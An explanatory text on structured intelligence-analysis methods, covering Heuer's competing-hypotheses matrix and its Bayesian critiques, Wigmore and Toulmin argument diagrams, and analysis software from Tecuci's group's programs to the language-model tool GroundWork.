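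A finer scale helps a little. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a common version of ACH that rates each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent) and adds up only the negative ratings. If items 1 and 2 each get −1 under A, and item 3 gets −2 under B, A and B tie at −2.

ACH goes wrong in the size of its penalties, not in adding them up. If each cell held the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability, the totals would agree exactly with Bayes' rule. A probability of 60% would have a penalty of 0.22, 40% would have 0.40 and 3% would have 1.52. A's penalties would add up to 1.02 and B's to 1.97. The difference is 0.95, and 10 to the power of 0.95 is 8.9, the likelihood ratio in the table.

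### Supporting evidence

Mandel and colleagues object to leaving out the positive ratings. In their example, hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five items, and B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B ranks first because its only penalty is smaller, even though A fits four of the five items very well and B hardly fits any. If the ratings from −2 to +2 stand for probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the evidence favours A by 2.5 to 1.

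On the logarithmic scale, a neutral item with a probability of 50% has a penalty of 0.30, while an item that the hypothesis strongly predicts has almost none. ACH gives both a penalty of zero, so it doesn't count the strongly predicted item as support for the hypothesis.

Heuer's preference for negative evidence has some merit, though, because a single item can hurt a hypothesis much more than it can help it. Compared with a rival that gives an item a probability of 50%, a hypothesis can gain at most a factor of 2, since no probability exceeds 100%, but it loses a factor of 50 if it gives the item only 1%. Small gains still accumulate, and six items that each double the odds outweigh that factor of 50.

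### Prior probabilities

The matrix also leaves out how likely each hypothesis was at the start. A task in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) shows how much this can matter. UK intelligence analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of twelve features, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe. In the matrix, a feature is inconsistent with a tribe if less than half the tribe matches the man in having or lacking it.

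| Tribe | Share of the population | Inconsistent items | Probability with equal priors | Probability with population shares as priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 5 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 5 | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 5 | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 7 | 15% | 31% |

The population shares move Acanda from first place to last. The count cannot separate Acanda, Bango and Conda, even if a feature with a probability of only 10% counts double. It also puts Dengo last, although Dengo is the second most likely tribe. Analysts trained in ACH did no better on this task than those without that training.

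An analyst can enter a prior as a row of the matrix, since Heuer allows assumptions as evidence. For the canister, the row might be "canisters usually go missing through mix-ups", which is inconsistent with theft. But it would count as only one inconsistency, however rare thefts are.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The guard's log also records a panel truck at the warehouse. If the analyst adds a row for this entry, the misplacement and project use hypotheses each get another inconsistency. But the log adds little if nobody doubts the film, because any truck on the site should be in the log whatever happened to the canister.

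An analyst can make the same mistake with Bayes' rule. In the earlier calculation, the forced lock and the film made theft 86% probable. Giving the log the same probabilities as the film and multiplying again would raise theft to 96%, or from "very likely" to "almost certain", even though both items concern the same truck. Using the rule properly requires asking how probable the log entry is *given the film*. The matrix has no place for that question, because each cell compares one item with one hypothesis.

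### Dividing the evidence into items

How an analyst divides the evidence can also change the ranking. Suppose searchers find nothing in three of the company's storerooms, and a misplaced canister had a 20% chance of being in each. If the canister was misplaced, the chance of finding nothing in all three is 40%, so an analyst who enters the search as one row marks it as inconsistent with misplacement. An analyst who enters each room separately gets 80% for the first, 75% for the second given that the first was empty, and 67% for the third given that the first two were. None of these is below 50%, so misplacement gets no new inconsistency. A third analyst might mark every empty room as inconsistent, adding three inconsistencies to misplacement's count.

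Project use has three inconsistencies, and the search adds none because under that hypothesis the canister would be in a laboratory. Misplacement therefore ties with project use in the first case, ranks ahead of it in the second and ranks behind it in the third. The division makes no difference under Bayes' rule, because 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.67 is still 0.40.

The philosopher Nicholaos Jones, one of the critics Dhami and colleagues cite, calls this the generality problem. He rejects the solution of preferring general items to detailed ones as ad hoc. He also rejects weighting items by their diagnosticity, because the analyst must still choose arbitrarily which items to weight.

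### Popper's falsification or likelihoods?

Heuer's advice to disprove hypotheses sounds like Karl Popper's philosophy of science, and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a handbook of analytic techniques with Heuer, calls ACH an application of it. Popper argued that observations can refute a universal law, as one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but can never prove it. Mandel and colleagues reply that intelligence hypotheses are seldom universal. Most concern particular events, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single item of evidence can rarely refute them. Evidence can also prove such a hypothesis. For example, finding the canister on the wrong shelf would prove that it was misplaced.

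Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, adds that falsification is a deduction. If a theory implies an observation that does not occur, the theory is false, but this gives no reason to think that any surviving theory is probably true. ACH, however, treats the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely. He concludes that ACH misapplies Popper and is an argument from ignorance, because it treats a lack of contrary evidence as a sign of truth.

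Niemoczynski is right that ACH is not falsification in Popper's sense, and Heuer wrote that the scientific method cannot be transferred whole to intuitive judgement. Niemoczynski's charge that ACH argues from ignorance seems less fair. His example is an analyst who finds no sign of Indian nuclear testing and so dismisses the possibility that India is testing in secret. Heuer uses India's 1998 tests to warn against the same mistake. He says that before analysts write that there is no evidence for something, they should ask whether they could expect to see any if it were true. If India could hide its preparations 80% of the time, analysts would be only 1.25 times as likely to see none if no test was planned as if one was.

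ACH is a rough form of likelihood reasoning that uses a few marks instead of numbers, and likelihoods explain the rest of Heuer's procedure better than Popper does. Evidence marked C (consistent) in every column doesn't help rank the hypotheses because its likelihood ratio is 1. An I (inconsistent) means that the evidence would be improbable if the hypothesis were true. Popper's refutation is the extreme case in which the evidence would be impossible, so the hypothesis's probability falls to zero. In most intelligence work, the probability of the inconsistent evidence is low but not zero, so a hypothesis with several inconsistencies can still be the most likely.

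Niemoczynski proposes replacing ACH with an "abductive hypothesis matrix", in which the analyst rates from 1 to 5 how well each hypothesis explains each item of evidence and adds up the ratings. In his invented Indian case, concealed testing scores 20, natural earthquakes 15 and no testing 11. His ACH matrix for the same case ranks natural earthquakes first, because two items count against them and three against each of the others. The new matrix counts supporting evidence, but it still has no priors, and the totals still depend on how the analyst divides the evidence into items. It can also count evidence twice. Niemoczynski rates the seismic signals as a better fit with testing because satellite images show construction at the test sites, and then counts those images again in a separate row. The contrast between the two matrices also depends on his ACH matrix allowing only "for" and "against",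 whereas Heuer allows degrees and even probabilities.

### Heuer's reply and weighted scores

Heuer anticipated part of the criticism. He writes that the matrix should not dictate the conclusion, because the analyst makes the decision and the matrix only records the reasons. In his view, an analyst who disagrees with the result has probably left out an important factor and should add it. This advice protects the analyst from an absurd total, but it weakens the case for the counting rule, since the analyst's judgement then has to correct it. An analyst could also keep adding rows until a favourite hypothesis wins, though colleagues can see the rows and dispute them individually.

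The ACH program that the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) developed with Heuer offers another repair. It lets analysts rate each item's credibility and relevance and weights inconsistencies by those ratings, so one from an unreliable source counts for less. In the three-item example, credibility ratings would not break the tie between A and B if all the items were equally credible. Rating item 3 as more relevant would break it, but an analyst would do that only after noticing that item 3 was decisive.

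Heuer also suggests replacing the marks with probabilities. For each cell, the analyst estimates how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. These estimates are the likelihoods that Bayes' rule needs, but Heuer's steps do not include multiplying them together or combining them with priors. Using probabilities also removes an ambiguity in the marks. Mandel and colleagues point out that ACH never defines "consistent", which could mean that the evidence is probable given the hypothesis, that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, or merely that the two seem to go together.

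### Bayesian networks

*Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) turns the matrix into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. In the simplest version, arrows run from the hypotheses to the items of evidence, and each hypothesis needs a prior probability. In one of the paper's tables, an item of evidence has a probability of 70% if a hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false. This gives a likelihood ratio of 70 to 1, whereas the matrix has only a plus.

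Their fictional case asks whether terrorists will attack oil facilities near Abadan in Iran, and its matrix shows what can happen when "consistent" has no definition. All seven items count against the hypothesis that there will be no attack, including the fact that the Abadan refinery can produce 0.37 million barrels a day. The refinery has that capacity whether or not anyone plans to attack it, so the fact cannot be improbable if there is no attack. Whoever filled in the cell seems to have asked whether the fact is a reason to expect an attack. Counting the minuses ranks an attack on the pipelines first, with two, and "no attack" last, with seven.

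The simple network is also limited because it cannot represent items of evidence that still depend on one another once the true hypothesis is known. Valtorta and colleagues consider this especially serious for rumours and deception. They add intermediate variables, such as the level of threat, that affect several items at once. This deals with the double counting, but the analyst has to supply many more numbers. The automatic conversion gives every pair marked with either a plus or a minus the same starting probability, one in seven for seven items, so all the information about strength and direction has to come later. Valtorta and colleagues had not yet tested the approach with working analysts.

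### Subjective logic

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, Pope and Jøsang (2005) address the refinery problem by separating two kinds of evidence. *Causal* evidence influences whether the hypothesis comes true, as the refinery's capacity might influence the terrorists' choice of target. *Derivative* evidence is a sign that accompanies the hypothesis, such as an intercepted call about an attack. For causal evidence, the analyst judges how probable the hypothesis is with and without the evidence, and for derivative evidence, how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false.

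Asking the wrong question about a piece of evidence can mislead an analyst. In 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst who asks how probable the warning would be if missiles were on their way might take it as a sign of missiles. Asking how probable the missiles are with and without the warning makes it easier to see that Kennedy meant to deter the Soviets from sending them.

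Pope and Jøsang illustrate derivative evidence with an example by Frank Stech and Christopher Elässer of the MITRE Corporation. An analyst learns that sensors have detected krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and infers a nuclear enrichment programme, overlooking that oil companies use krypton to find leaks in pipelines. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that enrichment has a prior probability of 10% and that sensors would detect krypton 90% of the time if it were happening. If they would detect krypton only 1% of the time without enrichment, the detection raises the probability of enrichment to 91%. If they would detect it 50% of the time without enrichment, because of the pipelines, the probability rises to only 17%.

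The analyst expresses judgements as *opinions*, which divide a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The probability is the belief plus the uncertainty multiplied by the base rate, which is the prior. With a belief of 0.7, a disbelief of 0.1, an uncertainty of 0.2 and a base rate of 0.5, the probability is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. This opinion is equivalent to having seen seven favourable cases and one unfavourable case. The format also shows how much evidence the probability is based on, since an opinion with no uncertainty could have the same probability of 0.8.

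The program calculates diagnosticity from these judgements, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the analyst does not have to estimate it separately. The calculation also accounts for what the absence of an item would mean. If 99% of patients with one illness and 80% of those with another have a fever, a fever favours the first illness by only 1.24 to 1, but a normal temperature favours the second by 20 to 1.

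The system's treatment of base rates is less convincing. For events that can happen only once, Pope and Jøsang recommend equal base rates, partly so that analysts don't count the same information twice, in the base rate and again as evidence. But equal base rates bring back the problem with listing both "misplaced" and "lost", which here would cut theft's starting probability from 33% to 25%.

The second is the way the system combines items. It forms an opinion about the hypothesis from each item and merges the opinions with a "consensus" operator, which in effect adds up the cases behind them. Two opinions like the one above merge into fourteen favourable cases and two unfavourable ones, which gives a probability of 83%. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule would multiply 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and get 94%. Consensus is reasonable for two estimates of the same quantity, but it understates the combined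 force of two independent items that support the same conclusion. Another variant, *An evidential model for the analysis of competing hypotheses*, uses belief functions, a related kind of mathematics, to represent uncertainty about how much each item weighs.

All these versions can still reduce a whole argument to a single number or mark. The philosopher Tim van Gelder objects that an item of evidence is not, on its own, consistent or inconsistent with a hypothesis. The forced lock counts against misplacement only if employees do not force locks when they lose their keys, and only if the locksmith is right that somebody forced it. The canister matrix has one cell for all of this, so a colleague who disagrees with the "I" (inconsistent) in that cell cannot see which of these statements to dispute.

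## How is a hypothesis broken into parts and drawn as an argument?

Van Gelder objects that the cell for the forced lock under "misplaced" hides several statements, any of which a colleague might dispute. In an argument diagram, the analyst writes out each statement separately and links it to whatever it supports. A colleague who doubts the conclusion can follow the links down to the statement that causes the doubt.

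### Wigmore's charts

Wigmore had spent years on a huge treatise about the American law of evidence, which is mostly rules about what a court must exclude. Those rules give lawyers little help with the evidence a court admits. He drew his charts to determine the "net persuasive effect of a mixed mass of evidence" (quoted in Leclerc, Verges and Vial, 2022).

A Wigmore chart has a numbered list of statements and a drawing in which numbered shapes stand for them. Goodwin (2000) describes the conventions in *Wigmore's Chart Method*, where a square stands for a witness's testimony and a circle for any other claimed fact. Arrows run upward from each statement to the one it supports. If something might explain a fact away, the analyst puts it in a triangle to the left, and any answer to that explanation goes in a triangle to the right.

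One of Wigmore's own charts covers a 1901 murder case in which prosecutors accused a man named Umilian of killing Jedrusik, who worked for the same employer. One branch of the chart represents the argument that Umilian wanted revenge because Jedrusik had falsely accused him of planning bigamy. The more detailed statements below it are that Umilian's priest received a letter alleging that Umilian already had a family in the old country, that Jedrusik wrote the letter under a false name, that the priest told Umilian about it and at first refused to perform his marriage, and that the allegation was untrue. Each statement is supported by a square representing the witnesses who testified to it.

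A possible objection, on the left, is that the priest did perform the wedding in the end, so Umilian may have stopped caring. The two answers on the right are that the men still met every day and that Umilian's wife stayed there too, so the anger and jealousy probably lasted.

In Heuer's matrix, all this would be one row with a C (consistent) under "Umilian did it". Writing out the steps shows where the argument could fail and that a step is missing. Jedrusik used a false name, so the letter gave Umilian a motive only if he found out who wrote it, and no statement in this branch covers that.

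Wigmore also used symbols to show how strongly the person drawing the chart believed each statement, but he did not think a chart could settle what anyone ought to believe. The chart's purpose was to make one person's reasoning explicit enough to check.

### Toulmin's model

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed another way of taking an argument apart in 1958. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, explain its six roles with a city that is debating protected bike lanes. The forced lock can illustrate them too:

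| Role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement in dispute | Someone stole the canister |
| Grounds | The evidence for the claim | Somebody forced the lock |
| Warrant | The rule that makes the grounds bear on the claim | People with permission to open the locker use a key |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | The company gives a key to everyone it authorises |
| Qualifier | The strength or scope of the claim | Probably |
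| Rebuttal | A condition under which the claim may fail | Unless an employee had lost the key |

Separating the roles lets people disagree with one part of an argument and accept the rest. In the bike lane example, someone might agree that streets with protected lanes have fewer injuries but doubt that the lanes are the reason. Someone else might accept the argument only for busy roads. The matrix cannot record these partial disagreements. An analyst who marks the forced lock as inconsistent with "misplaced" has relied on the warrant, usually without stating it.

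Wigmore thought that analysts should almost never write out the warrant. Courts accept arguments such as "this witness is related to the defendant, so he is biased" without anyone stating the general rule about relatives. If a lawyer did state it, the judge would have to use the same common sense to decide whether to accept it, so the doubt would only shift from the inference to the rule.

Goodwin supports him with an example from the Roman teacher Quintilian, in which a man has blood on his cloak and an accuser infers that he took part in a stabbing. The warrant would be something like "people with bloody cloaks have usually taken part in stabbings", which is false, but the blood is evidence against the man. Most bloodstains have innocent causes, but a bloodstain is still more probable on a killer than on a bystander, so the likelihood ratio favors guilt.

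Wigmore lists the innocent causes and tries to rule them out. Perhaps the man had sacrificed a chicken, but his neighbour testifies that he is an atheist who never sacrifices. Perhaps he had a nosebleed, but a doctor has examined his nose and found nothing wrong.

The two approaches overlap a good deal. The lost key is a rebuttal in Toulmin's model and a triangle on the left in Wigmore's chart, and someone has to think of it in both cases. Wigmore's layout also has a place for the reply and the evidence for it. Toulmin's model is more useful when the rule is in doubt and someone could test it. Wigmore made an exception for such cases, such as when an expert can testify that nobody could have seen the event from where the witness stood.

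### Breaking a hypothesis into parts

Tecuci and Schum's group developed a procedure for producing the statements in an argument diagram. Tecuci and colleagues trace it to the work of Wigmore, Toulmin and Schum, and to problem reduction, an artificial intelligence technique that splits a problem into simpler ones, solves those, and combines the solutions.

The analyst first asks what else would have to be true if the hypothesis were true. The answers are necessary conditions, and each suggests evidence to look for. The analyst also asks, more broadly, what would favour or disfavour the hypothesis, which adds statements that need not be true but would make it more or less probable. The analyst then treats each of these statements as a smaller hypothesis and asks the same questions about it.

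The training course that Boicu and colleagues describe uses the hypothesis that Hakka, a fictional apocalyptic sect, has chemical weapons. One way to support this hypothesis is to show that Hakka develops the weapons, which requires expertise, production materials and funds. The outline below gives that argument and adds branches for a second route to the weapons and an argument against the hypothesis.

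- Hakka has chemical weapons
  - For: Hakka develops chemical weapons, which requires all of these:
    - Hakka has the expertise
      - A member of Hakka has a bachelor's degree in chemistry
        - Evidence: a source reports that a member has this degree
    - Hakka has the production materials
    - Hakka has the funds (an assumption)
  - For (added): Hakka bought or stole finished weapons
  - Against (added): police searched all of Hakka's buildings and found no weapons

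Expertise, materials and funds form a *conjunction*, so the argument needs all three. Developing weapons and buying them are independent lines of argument, so either would be enough. Tecuci and colleagues describe each line as a separate strategy, with its own relevance, for showing that the hypothesis is true or false.

Confusing a conjunction with independent lines of argument can ruin an analysis. If the analyst enters expertise, materials and funds as independent lines, a rich sect with no chemist and no chemicals looks like a probable owner of chemical weapons. If the analyst puts "develops" and "bought" in a conjunction, Hakka must have done both to own the weapons. Keeping independent lines separate also limits the effect of contrary evidence. Proof that Hakka has no chemist would defeat the argument that it developed the weapons, but it could still have bought them.

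The three requirements are necessary for developing chemical weapons but not sufficient, since a university chemistry department meets all of them. The example leaves out whether Hakka wants such weapons. It also moves from "develops" to "has", although a sect can work on a weapon for years without finishing one. An analyst can deal with these gaps by lowering the relevance of the conjunction, which is the probability that Hakka develops weapons if all three parts are true. The analyst can also add "Hakka intends to make chemical weapons" as a fourth part, which is better because someone can investigate it.

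The process stops at statements that evidence can decide. "Hakka has the expertise" is too general, because hardly any document or witness would report it directly, but a university can confirm or deny that someone has a chemistry degree. An analyst could still keep splitting statements almost forever, and Wigmore gave no rule for when to stop. Goodwin, who has taught students to draw charts, suggests the practical rule of drawing a step only if there is a definite doubt for it to overcome.

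### The report, the fact and the conclusion

The lowest branch of the Hakka argument contains two inferences. The analyst first infers that a member has a chemistry degree, because a source with a record of accurate reports says so. From the degree, the analyst then infers that Hakka has the expertise to develop chemical weapons.

The two inferences are uncertain for different reasons. The first depends only on the source. If the report is true, the member has the degree, so the report's relevance is "certain". Boicu and colleagues rate its credibility as "very likely" because of the source's record. The second would be uncertain even if the source were perfect, because a bachelor's course teaches the basics and the member may never have learned how to make weapons. They rate the relevance of the degree to the expertise as only "likely", and the conclusion can be no stronger than that.

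By separating the inferences, the analyst can see what each new item of evidence would change. A copy of the diploma would remove the doubt about the source but would not show that the member can make nerve gas. A witness who had seen the member run a pesticide laboratory would support the expertise directly, even if the member had no degree. Boicu and colleagues therefore advise writing down the fact each item of evidence reports before connecting it to anything higher in the argument.

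### How credible is a source?

Tecuci and colleagues have standard patterns for judging credibility. The 2019 pattern for a person who reports having observed an event has three parts: competence (whether the person could observe and understand the event), veracity (whether the person is telling the truth) and accuracy (whether the person observed the event correctly).

Each part has further parts. Veracity depends on whether other evidence corroborates or contradicts the report and whether the source is trustworthy. Trustworthiness depends on the source's character, the truthfulness of earlier reports, and whether the report serves any of the source's goals. In the canister case, Ralph's statement that nobody checked out the canister would serve his goals if he were the thief.

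The pattern also gives a rating when the analyst knows about only some of the parts. A report is certain if its source is competent, truthful and accurate. If the analyst knows only that the source is competent and truthful, the report is "likely". If the analyst knows only that the source is truthful, it is "barely likely", because an honest source can be wrong.

For Hakka, the pattern suggests that "very likely" may be too strong. A record of accurate reports is good evidence that the source is honest and usually observes well, but it does not show how the source could know about this member's education. Someone who saw the diploma is in a much better position to know than someone who heard the member boast about it. In the second case the evidence is second-hand, and *TIACRITIS System and Textbook* (Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues, 2010) requires the analyst to assess both the original source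 and the person who passed the information on.

The questions about credibility depend on the type of evidence. Schum (2013) finds in Wigmore's work the idea of studying evidence by its form, whatever its subject. Tecuci and colleagues distinguish these types:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real tangible evidence | The thing itself | The broken lock |
| Demonstrative tangible evidence | A representation of a thing | The security film |
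| Testimonial evidence | A person's report, from observation, second hand or as an opinion | Ralph's statement |
| Authoritative record | A source that people accept as true | A tide table |
| Missing evidence | Evidence that the analyst expected but did not find | A check-out entry, if somebody took the canister for a project |

The analyst asks whether the security film is authentic, accurate and reliable, but questions about honesty or motive don't apply. Missing evidence is the easiest type to forget because nobody hands it in. The analyst finds it by looking for necessary conditions, which must hold if the hypothesis is true. If Hakka makes chemical weapons, it must have got the ingredients somewhere, so the analyst can check suppliers' records. A search that finds no purchase counts against the hypothesis to the extent that a purchase would have left a trace.

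### From Disciple-LTA to Cogent

Tecuci's group has built these ideas into a series of programs since the mid-2000s. The first prototype for intelligence analysts was Disciple-LTA, described in papers from 2005 to 2008. TIACRITIS, a web-based program for training analysts, followed in 2010, together with a textbook. In one of its exercises, students assess whether the United States will be the global leader in wind power within a decade. One branch of the argument covers why the country might want to lead, and it leads down to the statement that the United States imports huge quantities of oil. Students then search the internet for evidence on that statement. Disciple-CD and Cogent came later.

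In these programs, the analyst writes the hypothesis and sub-hypotheses, attaches evidence and rates it. The program adds the right credibility pattern for each type of evidence and calculates the ratings higher up in the argument. It also learns from finished analyses. For example, TIACRITIS generalized the canister case to the problem of whether someone stole one thing from a place with the help of another, and it can suggest the same breakdown for similar problems.

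Boicu, Tecuci and Marcu (2012), in *Rapid Argumentation Capture from Analysis Reports*, turned the reasoning in a report on Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, into a reusable argument about whether a terrorist group is pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Reuse saves a lot of work, but it also copies the argument's gaps. Aum Shinrikyo made its own nerve gas, so an analyst who uses that case as a template for another sect has to remember to add the possibility of buying it.

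Boicu and colleagues use a program called Cogent for the second half of their team exercise. The team first agrees on rival answers and writes a short informal argument for each. The argument for the theft of the canister is a single sentence about the truck. Each member then works alone in Cogent to turn the sentences into full diagrams, with arguments for a hypothesis on the left under a green square and arguments against it on the right under a pink one. At the end, Cogent generates a structured report, which the analyst edits.

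Before that, Cogent checks the diagrams for errors and warning signs. If a hypothesis has only favouring arguments, and those have only favouring evidence, it warns the analyst about possible bias towards confirming that hypothesis. It can also warn that the analyst may have settled for the first good enough answer or ignored how incomplete the evidence is. These checks concern the shape of the diagram, so an analyst could satisfy the first one by adding a weak objection. The reminder is still useful because missing objections are easy to overlook after hours of building a diagram.

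### GroundWork

In Cogent, the analyst breaks the hypothesis into parts. In GroundWork, which Vink and colleagues presented in 2026, a large language model does much of the first draft. The user uploads documents and states the purpose of the analysis. The model then picks out claims, grounds, warrants, backing, qualifiers and rebuttals, and links them to their source passages. This record stays fixed, and the user builds a separate argument from it, adding statements where necessary.

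Vink and colleagues define thirteen core operations on the argument. People perform twelve of them, such as adding, linking, rating and deleting statements. The model can perform only the remaining one, recording a result such as a suggested rebuttal. The suggestion stays out of the argument until a person accepts it.

This lets people decide what enters the argument but gives them less control over what they see. The model selects the passages it classifies as arguments, chooses which to retrieve for a given claim, and initially labels each one as for or against it. Users can overrule a label, but they are unlikely to notice a passage that the model skipped. Vink and colleagues used small models, Qwen 2.5 14B for the extraction and GPT-5.1-nano for the conversation, so a stronger model would probably miss fewer passages.

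GroundWork also brings back Heuer's matrix. The user puts two or more claims side by side, and the program lists the evidence in rows, with the items that best distinguish the claims at the top. In one demonstration, an analyst asks whether the United States can close its supply gap in rare-earth permanent magnets within five years, and enters "can" and "cannot" as the rival judgements. The evidence comes from five public reports, two by the Government Accountability Office and one each by the US Geological Survey, the RAND research organisation and the Department of Energy.

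The matrix did not separate the two judgements. The reports describe how little the country produces, how much it depends on China, and where it could invest in refining and manufacturing. All of that would be true today whether or not the new plants are running in five years, so the likelihood ratio of this evidence is close to 1. The analyst in the demonstration treats this lack of separation as the main finding, and records what would settle the question, mainly how fast the United States and its allies expand processing and magnet production. The analyst also adds a qualifier that stockpiles help only in the short term.

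This result is sensible, but a table alone could have produced it. A second demonstration shows the diagram's value better. A researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when doctors add it to an existing treatment, and finds sixteen items of evidence for the claim and four against. Twelve of the sixteen come from four studies in mice. In the one clinical trial, 27.7% of patients responded to the combination and 36.0% to the existing treatment alone. The whole case for the claim rests on the warrant that what works in mice works in people. This warrant appears in none of the papers, and the program marks it as inferred. Toulmin's advice to write out the warrant is better here than Wigmore's advice to leave it out, because the warrant is the weakest part of the argument and there is evidence against it.

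Vink and colleagues wrote these demonstrations themselves, so they show what someone can do with the program but not whether it helps analysts notice more than they would by reading the reports. Their other evidence is a study with four experts from their own professional networks: a data analyst in consulting, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. None was an intelligence analyst. The researchers walked each expert through an example in a single video call of about an hour. Nobody used GroundWork for their own work, and the study did not compare it with another tool. The study can show what the format lacks, but not whether using it improves anyone's conclusions.

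The experts did find that the format doesn't show how much each item should count. The lawyer pointed out that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs any amount of support from lower courts. The immunologist gave little weight to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, and the data analyst worried about combining a text from 2026 with a diagram from 2019. Toulmin's roles show that an item supports a claim, but Tecuci's ratings of credibility and relevance are needed to show how much weight it deserves. The data analyst's more basic reservation was that a finished structure takes away the work of organising the documents by hand, which is how she or he comes to understand them.

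### What goes wrong

Parts of a diagram often overlap. Suppose the analyst adds "Hakka bought nerve gas from a dealer" and "Hakka obtained nerve gas abroad" as independent lines, when both refer to the same deal with a foreign dealer. The hypothesis then appears to have two sources of support. A reader will only notice the duplication by comparing the two branches at their lowest level. The analyst can avoid overlap more easily by specifying who did what, and when, in every statement.

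A related problem is time, which Tillers and Schum object that Wigmore's charts do not properly take into account. In the Hakka argument, the sect might have had a chemist, the materials and the funds, but the chemist may have left two years before the money arrived. Each part would then be true when tested separately, even though the sect never had all three at once. Adding "at the same time" to the parts fixes this, but only if the analyst thinks to do it.

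Analysts also leave out rebuttals. Supporting arguments tend to be in the documents, but the best objection may be one that no author had reason to write down. In GroundWork's third demonstration, a lawyer defends the US Air Force, which had failed to report a man's criminal record to the FBI before he bought guns and carried out a mass shooting. She asks the program for evidence on whether the failure caused the deaths and finds only two items against that claim. She has to add her side's main reply herself, which is that the man planned and carried out the attack five years after leaving the Air Force. Wigmore's chart at least has a space for an objection to the left of every inference, so a missing one is visible.

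A diagram for a single favourite hypothesis can look convincing but prove very little, because an analyst can judge whether evidence is relevant without considering any rival. For example, the chemistry graduate fits a sect that makes weapons, but also one that makes soap. The matrix exposes this better, because the analyst has to mark the graduate under both hypotheses and sees the same mark twice. So it makes sense to draw a diagram for every hypothesis and compare how the main evidence bears on each.

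Goodwin finds that Wigmore's layout works well when the alternative to "X did it" is simply "X did not do it", but badly when the alternative is a full story such as "Y did it and framed X". In that story, every item of evidence against X has the same explanation, that Y planted it. The analyst has to copy the whole argument about Y next to each item or refer to it in shorthand. Either way, the reader can no longer see at a glance which inferences have survived their objections.

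Diagrams grow quickly. If every statement splits into three over five levels, one hypothesis has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 statements, and three competing hypotheses have 1,092. Goodwin mentions a student's chart that was 37 feet long and another with 613 numbered statements. Wigmore wanted the chart to let people see all the evidence together, which isn't possible when it is 37 feet long.

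The usual remedy is a master chart with only the top two or three levels, and a separate chart for each branch below. The analyst can also keep undisputed branches short and save the detail for statements that could change the ranking. Both remedies hide some of the detail. For example, a reader who looks only at the master chart sees that Hakka "has the expertise", but not that this rests on one bachelor's degree.

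## What is done when a part of the argument has no evidence?

The argument that the sect Hakka develops chemical weapons has three parts: expertise, production materials and funds. The analyst has a report about a chemistry graduate but no evidence about the sect's money. Boicu and colleagues enter "Hakka has funds" as an assumption and rate it "likely" (55% to 70%), based on common sense and knowledge of similar cases. The analyst can then rate the whole hypothesis, and a reader of the diagram can see which part is an assumption.

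The rating depends on which cases the analyst counts as similar. Suppose, with invented figures, that 13 of 20 sects of Hakka's size could pay for a laboratory. The assumption that Hakka could pay for one would then be rated 65%. If the analyst looked only at sects that made chemical weapons, the rating would be near 100%, because poor sects never get that far. That rating would be misleading, because the analyst needs to know how many sects have money, including those that never made weapons.

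### Assumptions, missing evidence and warrants

"We have no evidence of funds" can mean two things. If nobody has looked into Hakka's finances, the assumed 65% probability that it has funds stands. If investigators have searched its bank accounts and found almost nothing, that result is itself evidence, of the type Tecuci and colleagues call missing evidence. Suppose the search would find the money 80% of the time if Hakka had any, and never if it had none. Finding nothing then lowers the probability of funds from 65% to 27%, so an analyst can no longer assume that funds are likely.

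An unstated warrant is harder to spot. "Hakka has funds" is a statement about one sect, but inferring "Hakka has the expertise" from the chemistry degree relies on the general rule that such graduates know enough to make weapons. Once an analyst writes the rule down, it becomes an assumption with a probability that colleagues can dispute.

An analyst can also mistake an old conclusion for evidence. If last year's assessment describes Hakka as rich, the analyst needs to check whether its writer had seen any accounts or made the same assumption.

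### Questioning the assumptions

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* describes a technique for this, the key assumptions check. Analysts write down their current conclusion, list every premise behind it, ask why each one must be true, and keep only those that must be true for the conclusion to hold. They also note what information would show that a premise is false. *Key Assumptions Check*, a summary of the procedure, adds useful questions, such as whether an assumption was once true but is less so now.

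The example is the sniper who terrorised the Washington, DC, area in 2002. Investigators first assumed a single white man with military training who drove a white van. The check splits this description into parts, which deserve very different ratings. The sniper was highly likely to be male, but the evidence for the van was only what witnesses thought they had seen. Police eventually arrested two black men in a blue car, one of them an army veteran. The van was the most damaging mistake because officers looking for white vans would let a blue car pass.

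The check is weak because the people doing it usually share the assumption. Davis (2002) gives an example in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, US analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon, because they assumed it needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran. So many of them believed this that hardly anyone examined it, and their reports did not make clear how much their judgment depended on it.

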